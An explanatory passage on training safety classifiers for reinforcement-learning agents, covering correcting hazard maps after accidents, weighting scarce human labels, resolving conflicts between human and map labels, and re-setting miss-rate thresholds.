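When an accident reveals a missing hazard, correcting the map is better than adding a single label. Suppose the designers forgot the lava at (3,2), and the agent falls in by moving right from (3,1). A table of past mistakes would gain one entry, and the agent could still fall in from the gap or from the other side. If the designers instead add the lava to the map and recompute the labels, all three state-action pairs that lead into it are labeled unsafe after one accident. On the track, recomputing the labels from a corrected map would also identify the states from which the agent can no longer stop in time.

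Some human labels, such as an objection to a drone flying too low over a table, can't be marked on a map, so the designers have to train the classifier on them directly. If it trains on them alone, it may forget what it learned from the map, much as the Pong agent forgot its penalty. If the designers add 120 human labels to the 55,200 map labels from the small lava grids, the human labels will be only 0.2 per cent of the data and may have little effect. The designers should therefore mix both kinds into every batch and give the human labels more weight.

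A person's labels will sometimes disagree with the map's. If a person blocks an action that the map labels as safe, they may have seen a hazard missing from the map or may just be cautious, so refusing the action is safer until someone has checked. If a person accepts an action that the map labels as unsafe, the map is more likely to be right, since people often can't tell when an accident many steps ahead is already unavoidable.

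After adding new labels, the designers have to set the threshold again, using separate examples of the new hazards. If a person has labelled only 25 flights that went too close to a table, the designers can't guarantee a miss rate below 3.8 per cent for such flights, however many lava examples they get from the map.
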